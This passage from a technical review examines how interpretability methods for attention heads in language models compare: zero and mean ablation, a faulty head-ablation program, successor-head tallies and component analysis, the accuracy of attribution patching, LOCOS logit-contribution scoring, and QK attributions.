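Zero ablation also shrinks the residual stream more reliably than the alternatives, so the rescaling by the final normalisation described earlier happens more often. Rushing and Nanda measured this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect helped most. The stream shrank on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and about 91% when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even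 where the head had been helping. They estimate that normalisation could account for about 30% of self-repair.

This effect can't explain why accuracy survived in Llama-3.1. Rescaling the final residual stream multiplies the variable part of every logit by the same factor, so by itself it usually doesn't change which token is most likely. It does change logits and probabilities, which researchers often prefer to accuracy as measures, for other reasons.

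### Removing the wrong numbers

Some ablations don't remove a head at all. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes an error in an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 Small. The model has 12 heads per layer, each producing a vector z_h of width 64. The attention layer places these vectors side by side and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by an output matrix, which is the same as adding up the contributions of the heads:

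layer output = Σ_h z_h W_O(h)

To remove head h, a program must set z_h to zero before this multiplication. The faulty program set 64 coordinates of the layer's output to zero instead. It ran without an error message because the output has 768 coordinates, the same number as the 12 head vectors joined together. But each output coordinate is a sum over all 12 heads, so the program removed a small part of every head's contribution rather than all of head h's.

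Huang compared the two methods on a task in which the model read four random words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057. Their lists of the five most important heads had none in common, as would usually happen with two unrelated rankings. Repeating the comparison with DistilGPT2, a smaller model, gave a correlation of 0.001.

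There is no sign of this error in Elhelo and Geva's experiment, since deleting arbitrary coordinates would be unlikely to eliminate every correct capital while leaving other relations intact. But if a study reported only a small ablation effect for a high-tally head, readers couldn't rule out the error and could mistake it for a failure of the tally.

### When accuracy can't move

Huang's experiments also show that accuracy can miss the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 Small completed 99.5% of the word lists correctly, but the average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%. That probability can fall a long way before another word becomes more likely. Removing one of the five most important heads multiplied it by about 0.66 on average. On simple additions, the model's accuracy was already 0%, so no ablation could lower it.

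Both problems occur in Elhelo and Geva's results. Llama-3.1's accuracy of 0.98 on pronouns could hide a large loss of confidence, which measuring log-probabilities would reveal. GPT-2 xl had little accuracy to lose, since it gave the correct first letter for only 18% of words when intact, and it still did so for 16% after losing 62 heads. In Pythia 12B, the largest relative drop on control tasks was 33%, but this was a fall from 0.03 to 0.02.

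*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports a case on the task with two names where accuracy barely reflected the damage from removing heads. In OLMoE 1B-7B, removing five heads that attended to the repeated name left accuracy almost unchanged but shrank the correct name's lead over the repeated one from 3.95 to 0.95 logits.

Huang selected the five most important heads on half of the word lists and tested them on the other half. Removing them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. But four of the five were in the first two layers, and removing them also affected the additions. In the first run, they seemed to matter somewhat more for the word lists than for the additions, but a larger run gave no good evidence of a difference. The heads were important for the task without being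 specific to it, and a large ablation effect alone can't show whether a head is specific to a task.

### The same task in different models

Even a careful ablation may reveal more about one model than about a type of head. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* applied the same procedure to four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. It selected groups of heads by where they attended, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with the damage from doing the same to ten random groups in the same layers. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same most important group with a similar effect.

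On the task with two names, removing heads that attend to the preceding token lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points. The most important heads in OLMo attended to the repeated name, and removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points. In OLMoE, the most important heads attended to the correct name, as the name movers do in GPT-2 Small, and removing them lowered accuracy by 18 points. Removing heads that attend to the correct name raised Pythia's accuracy by 7 points.

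The Pythia results also show that removing groups of heads separately can be misleading. Removing the heads that attended to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 33 points. Removing them together with the heads that attended to the correct name lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name on average. The second group had seemed unimportant or even obstructive, but it evidently mattered once the first was missing.

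Random groups were not always a reliable baseline. In OLMo, removing five random heads from the first layer lowered accuracy on sequences such as days and months by 57.5 points on average, because the model needs this layer to process any input. The study also reports that GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one in only 57% of sentences, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. The sentences differed, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the study's other figures deserve some caution until someone explains it.

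These differences between models don't show that tallies fail in other models, because the study chose heads by attention and never examined their OV circuits. The heads in Pythia 1B that attend to the correct name may copy names as well as those in GPT-2 Small. If they do, a tally would correctly describe what they write, and it would still be true, as ablation indicates, that Pythia can do this task without them while its other heads are working. Scoring those five heads for name copying would show whether they copy names as well, with no further ablations.

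## Attribution, and four methods applied to the same successor heads

Most of the experiments above compare the tally with only one other measure. Ameisen and Batson scored the heads of a single 18-layer model for succession in four ways. A tally and an independent component analysis used the weights, while mean ablation and attribution used the model's behaviour on counting sequences. The tally, the component analysis and the ablation gave mostly the same top heads. Attribution gave the same best head but otherwise ranked the heads differently.

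The study is a short note in a collection of preliminary results, which Anthropic asks readers to treat like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting. Ameisen and Batson don't name the model. They describe how well the methods agree using ranks and words, and don't give a correlation coefficient.

### The tally in the 18-layer model

Under the strict rule described earlier, the best head scored about 80%. It raised the scores of the successor and its near-equivalents, but also those of later items in the same sequence, such as "3" and "4" when it attended to "1". It almost always lowered the scores of earlier items, which helps to rule out numbers the text has already passed in a counting sequence.

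The second-best head scored about 60%, and its errors stayed within a category. When it missed on a number, it still promoted a number, as a numeral or a word, and when it missed on a day or a month, it promoted another day or month. The tally counts every miss the same way, so a head that promoted random tokens for the other 40% would have the same score.

### Splitting the tables into components

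Both heads seemed to combine succession with a general preference for tokens of the same category. Ameisen and Batson used independent component analysis to look for such patterns across all heads at once.

With n ordinal tokens, each head has an n-by-n table of logits. They wrote out each table as one long row of n² numbers and stacked the rows of all the heads into a matrix X. The analysis then approximates this matrix as a product:

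X ≈ L C

Each row of C is a component, which can be reshaped back into an n-by-n table and read like a head's table. Each row of L holds one head's loadings, which measure how much of each component the head contains.

Many pairs of L and C would fit X equally well. Principal component analysis, a more common method, chooses components that are perpendicular to each other. Independent component analysis instead makes the loadings as statistically independent as possible. It looks for loadings whose distribution is far from a bell curve, because mixtures of independent quantities tend to be closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves. The method suits attention heads if, as Ameisen and Batson expected, most heads have almost none of a given function and a few have a lot. It also allows for a function that is split across several heads that perform it together.

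One component mostly represented succession, but it partly mixed related sequences, mapping "1" to "2", "two" and "second". Another represented copying and mapped "Monday" to both "Monday" and "Mon". A few represented categories. In one of these, any numeral or English number word promoted small numbers, such as "3", "three" and "third", almost equally.

A simplified example shows how the components combine. Suppose that when a head attends to "Monday", the succession component raises only "Tuesday", the copying component raises only "Monday", and the category component raises all seven days, each by 1. Two imaginary heads could then have these loadings and logits:

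| | Succession loading | Copying loading | Category loading | Logit for Monday | Logit for Tuesday | Logit for any other day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head X | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Head Y | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Head X is a hit in the successor tally. Head Y is a miss because "Monday" scores slightly higher than "Tuesday", but its succession loading of 0.8 shows that it still promotes the successor. Head X's negative copying loading means it suppresses the word it attends to, so copying and suppression share one component. Ameisen and Batson note that dictionary learning, a related method, would separate the two if restricted to positive loadings.

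The components are consistent with Gould and colleagues' explanation that these heads combine a representation of position with one of category. The succession component advances the position but retains only some information about which sequence it is in. The category components retain the type of sequence but not the position.

The heads with the highest tallies also had the largest loadings on the succession component. This is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because both scores come from the same tables. If the vectors recorded after the first MLP were a poor substitute for the late heads' actual inputs, both scores would be wrong in the same way. Neither score accounts for where the heads attend. Unless the tables are rescaled first, the component analysis adds some information about strength, because heads with smaller logits have smaller loadings.

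### Ablation on counting sequences

To test whether these heads mattered in the running model, Ameisen and Batson gave it full ordinal sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5". They replaced each head's output with its average, measured the change in the correct successor's logit, and averaged that change over all tokens and sequences.

The three heads with the highest tallies, which also had the highest component loadings, ranked first, third and fifth by the effect of ablation. If the model had 200 heads and the tally were unrelated to the effect of ablation, the probability that all three would rank in the top five would be about 1 in 130,000. The heads with the highest tallies were therefore heads that the model used on these sequences.

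The heads in second and fourth place had low succession loadings and were in layers 3 and 5, well before the three successor heads in layers 10, 11 and 13. This matches the earlier prediction that some heads with low tallies would have large effects because they supply information to later components. Ameisen and Batson suggest, but did not test, that the two early heads might influence the queries or keys of the successor heads, or later MLPs. The two heads might also be important for almost any text, like the early heads that Huang found to affect both word lists and additions. Ablating them on text without sequences would help rule this out.

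The test sequences were also unusually easy, because the next token was always the successor and the item to increment was always the most recent one. In ordinary text, which is less regular, succession made up well under half of what Gould and colleagues' best successor head contributed. Ameisen and Batson propose checking whether their heads also increment lists and years, or help with sentences such as "The next day, Tuesday". The vectors for the tally also came from full ordinal sequences, so the tally and ablation might agree less on other text.

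### Why attribution might have disagreed

For the fourth method, Ameisen and Batson computed head attributions on the same sequences, following the gradient-based approach of attribution patching. The head that ranked first by the other three methods also ranked first by attribution. Otherwise, they were surprised to find "relatively low agreement" between attribution and each of the other methods. They don't give the other heads' ranks, so it's unclear how far the second successor head fell or where the two early heads ranked.

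Attribution's disagreement with ablation is the most surprising result, because attribution patching is meant to approximate an ablation and both methods used the same sequences. The tally leaves out attention, output size and later layers, yet its top three heads were all among the five most important by ablation. Ameisen and Batson tested none of the several possible explanations.

One is the softmax saturation described earlier. After a long run of numbers, a successor head may give nearly all its attention to the latest one, and a gradient would then underestimate the effect of any early head that helps the successor head find the right token. This could be true of the heads in layers 3 and 5.

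Direct and indirect effects can also nearly cancel. Suppose a head directly adds 1.00 to the correct logit, but later components respond by removing 0.90, so its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the response by 10%, at 0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. Self-repair makes direct and indirect effects oppose each other in this way, so estimates for heads with backups are especially prone to this error.

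The baseline is another possible cause. The ablation compared each head's output with its average, but Ameisen and Batson don't specify the baseline for their attributions. Suppose one head raises every number's logit by 2, whichever number it attends to, while another raises only the successor's, by 1. With a baseline of zero, the first head contributes 2 to the correct logit and the second contributes 1. With each head's average output over a sequence of 200 numbers as the baseline, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.995. The choice of baseline can therefore reverse the heads' order even when the gradient has no error.

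Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompts, so a head with a positive effect on one prompt and a negative effect on another still counts as important. With a signed average, those effects could cancel out, and the head could rank near the bottom.

Repeating the attributions with the same average outputs as the ablation would remove differences in baseline. If the remaining disagreement were mostly about early heads, a likely cause would be saturation or another non-linear effect in later layers.

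### How accurate attribution patching is

Other studies suggest that some disagreement of this kind is normal. Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared its estimates with the actual effects of patching in activations from another prompt, and counted the model runs needed to find the most important components and confirm their effects.

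Attribution patching found the important components with fewer runs than the other fast methods tested, such as patching random subsets of components. But in Pythia-12B, on a prompt about a city and its country, it ranked some important queries and keys much too low. Patching many of these caused large changes in attention. Recomputing the softmax, the correction described earlier, fixed much of this problem.

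For cancelling effects, they propose a correction called GradDrop. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates:

estimate = (1 / (L − 1)) · Σ_ℓ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

L is the number of layers. Suppose the model in the example above has 18 layers and the whole indirect effect of −0.99 passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 16 gives 0.01. The corrected estimate is (1.00 + 16 × 0.01) / 17, or about 0.07. This is much closer to the true 0.10, but the correction needs a backward pass for every layer.

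GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancelled on one prompt often didn't cancel on another. This counts somewhat against cancellation as the explanation for the successor heads, whose scores were also averages. But counting sequences are much alike, so the same effects could cancel on most of them.

Kramár and colleagues evaluated how well the method ranks components, not how well it estimates the size of their effects. They recommend using it to choose candidates and then actually patching the top ones. They didn't test replacement with zeros or averages, but expected their improvements to work there too.

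Zhang and Wang compared estimated rankings of whole heads with the rankings from actual patching. Kendall's rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 on factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B. At 0.35, the two methods put about 68% of all pairs of heads in the same order, and at 0.72 they do so for 86%, compared with 50% by chance. Gemma-2-2B's factual prompts had the best rank agreement, but the estimated effect sizes for the five most important components were off by an average of 52% of the spread of true effects.

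Their task most similar to succession required GPT-2 to complete a range of years with a later year. On average, about 70% of the top five heads by attribution patching were also in the top five by actual patching. The tally and ablation overlapped by roughly the same amount in the 18-layer model, where the top three heads by tally were among the five most important by ablation. It is therefore not unusual for a gradient-based ranking to differ noticeably from an ablation ranking, even when both use the same baseline.

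The second-order correction described earlier usually reduced the errors but could increase them. In Pythia-410M, it raised the average error on sentences with two names from 22% to 47% because the change in activations was too large for the approximation. Zhang and Wang then divided the change into K smaller steps and computed a new gradient and second-order term at each. In theory, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². With five steps, the error fell to 18%. On the years task in GPT-2, five steps raised the overlap in the top five from 70% to 83%.

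Their reliability score can identify many of the bad estimates without patching, but it raises many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, the recommended threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. It caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

Averaging over many sequences doesn't necessarily remove these errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the same components tend to err in the same direction from prompt to prompt. In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

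They use this regularity to correct the estimates. On a few prompts from the same task, they patch each component for real and record how far its estimate was from the measured effect. They then add the component's average error to its average estimate on new prompts:

corrected average = average estimate + average of (measured effect − estimate)

If a head's estimates on three such prompts were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 and its measured effects were 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8, the average correction would be 0.73. Adding this to an average estimate of 0.25 on new prompts would give 0.98.

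On factual prompts in two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this correction reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. Using the measured effects directly as the averages for new prompts gave errors 6 to 15 times larger than those of the corrected estimates. The method relies on errors that recur, so a correction learned on factual prompts may not work on counting sequences.

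Ameisen and Batson had already measured the ablation effect of every head, so they could have looked for such a pattern directly. A few heads with large, consistent errors would be easy to correct, while errors spread over most heads would suggest a difference in baseline or in what was measured.

### Scoring heads by what they add to an answer

Measuring what each head directly adds to the answer's logit also takes attention and output size into account, without a gradient. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* does this with a method called LOCOS, applied to questions about long texts. A single passage in each text holds the answer, but it may share no words with the question.

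In one of its examples, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" and promotes "Yuki", the name of a person the text connects with the tower. No list of word pairs could contain this relation because it exists only in that text. A head can write the name only if earlier layers have added information about Yuki to the residual stream at the position of "Tower".

The score builds on the quantity φ_j introduced earlier, the head's attention to position j multiplied by what it would add to the answer's logit from there. If the text has N tokens and the relevant passage has n, the score is

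Σ φ_j inside the passage − n / (N − n) · Σ φ_j outside it

The second term is what the head adds, on average, from a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. The researchers then average the score over many answers.

They illustrate the calculation with invented numbers for a passage of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000. The head adds 4.7 to the answer's logit from the passage and 58.3 from all the other tokens together. The score is 4.7 − (12/2,988) × 58.3, or about 4.5. Most of the head's contribution comes from outside the passage, but it is spread over so many tokens that it hardly lowers the score. A high score therefore means the head writes the answer much more strongly from the passage than from an average stretch of text.

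LOCOS and the tally both multiply a vector by the head's W_OV and compare the result with unembedding vectors. If an effective embedding replaced the vector at position j, φ_j would be α_j · M[s, t], the head's attention times an entry of M. Unlike the tally, LOCOS also accounts for the attention weight, the size of the output and the context, but the researcher has to know which passage holds the answer. It also doesn't measure whether the head raises other tokens more than the answer, which is the only thing a top-1 tally measures.

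The researchers tested the heads it selected in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's output in the right order. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 when intact.

| Heads selected by | ROUGE-L after ablating 5 heads | ROUGE-L after ablating 50 heads |
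|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Attention to a copied token, on literal questions | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Attention to a copied token, on non-literal questions | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered the score to nearly zero in four other models as well, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. The models could still answer arithmetic questions and recall facts that weren't in the text, so the ablation had not simply broken them.

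To find out how much of this came from the OV circuit, the researchers repeated the selection with the attention weight α_j in place of φ_j. Ablating 50 of the heads chosen this way left Qwen3-8B with a score of 0.148 and Qwen3-32B with 0.346. The two selections did about equally well in two other models. Attention alone did better in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Including what a head writes improved the selection in half of the models.

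In the successor study, Ameisen and Batson replaced a head's output with an average. The LOCOS researchers instead used an average to replace the head's query, the vector used to select which positions it attends to. They left its value and output weights unchanged, so the head still writes something, but where it attends no longer depends on the question. The fall to 0.000 therefore shows that Qwen3-8B needs these heads to attend selectively. Replacing the query would not affect a head that wrote the same thing from every position.

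LOCOS also agreed poorly with a test of single heads. The researchers ran two models on texts without the relevant passage and replaced one head's output at a time with its output from a run that included the passage. Of the ten heads with the largest effect, only two in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were among the top ten by LOCOS. This is still far more than chance would give, since Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads.

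Part of the difference may come from heads that matter only as a group, because restoring a single head wouldn't reveal them. LOCOS measures only direct effects, which favours late layers, but in Gemma-3-12B its list included several first-layer heads that the single-head test didn't find. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model compensates for these heads individually or later layers change the heads' output before it reaches the logits.

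### Explaining the attention weight

LOCOS takes attention weights from the running model without explaining them. Kamath and colleagues developed QK attributions to find out why a head attends where it does.

Before the softmax, a head's attention score for a pair of positions is

score = x_q W_QK x_kᵀ

where x_q is the residual-stream vector at the attending position and x_k the one at the attended position. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each vector as a sum of features, with f_a for those in x_q and g_b for those in x_k. Because the score is linear in each vector, it splits into one term for every pair of features:

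score = Σ_a Σ_b f_a W_QK g_bᵀ + terms for biases and unexplained parts

Sorting these terms by size shows which combinations of features attract the head's attention and which reduce it.

A second quantity, the head loading, measures how much a head contributes to the influence of one feature on another in the next layer. In the notation used here, it is

loading = a_s · a_t · (v_s W_OV v_tᵀ) · α

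where v_s and v_t are the directions of the two features, a_s and a_t are their strengths, and α is the head's attention weight. If v_s were a token's embedding and v_t a column of U, the bracket would be exactly an entry of M. A tally uses only the bracket, for tokens. The head loading multiplies it by the attention weight, and QK attributions trace the score behind that weight to pairs of features.

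The attention term can determine the whole answer. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red". They found two sets of heads that attended from the colour to "banana". The "concordance" heads did so when the colour matched and wrote features for plausible properties, while the "discordance" heads did so when it didn't match and wrote features for false statements.

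Both sets of heads read "banana", and the colour mainly affects which set attends to it. So even knowing exactly what each head writes would not be enough to predict whether the model will answer "Yes" or "No".

To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, but only in the vectors from which these heads compute their queries. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also change the answer. The same heads responded to whether "18+5=23" was correct, so they seem to detect matches more generally.

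Some of this is visible in the weights. The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. Positive eigenvalues mean that similar vectors at the two positions tend to raise the attention score, much as positive eigenvalues of M indicate copying. This suggests a way to search for matching heads without prompts, but Kamath and colleagues mention the eigenvalues only as supporting evidence and don't report testing them on other heads.

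QK attributions explain a head's score for one position, but its attention weight on that position also depends on its scores for all the others. Explaining why a head did not attend somewhere else still takes manual inspection. The method also needs sparse autoencoders for each layer, and the parts of the vectors that they fail to capture remain unexplained. More than one pair of features can also contribute to the same attention score. When Haiku completed "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", one pair matched the word after "Mary" and another matched the name of an aunt, so removing only one pair might not redirect the head.

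Kamath and colleagues' examples don't include succession, but the method could help explain the two early heads in the 18-layer model, in layers 3 and 5. If these early heads help the later successor heads find the latest item, ablating the early heads should weaken particular terms in the successor heads' attention scores. If those scores hardly change, the early heads are more likely to be acting through the MLPs.
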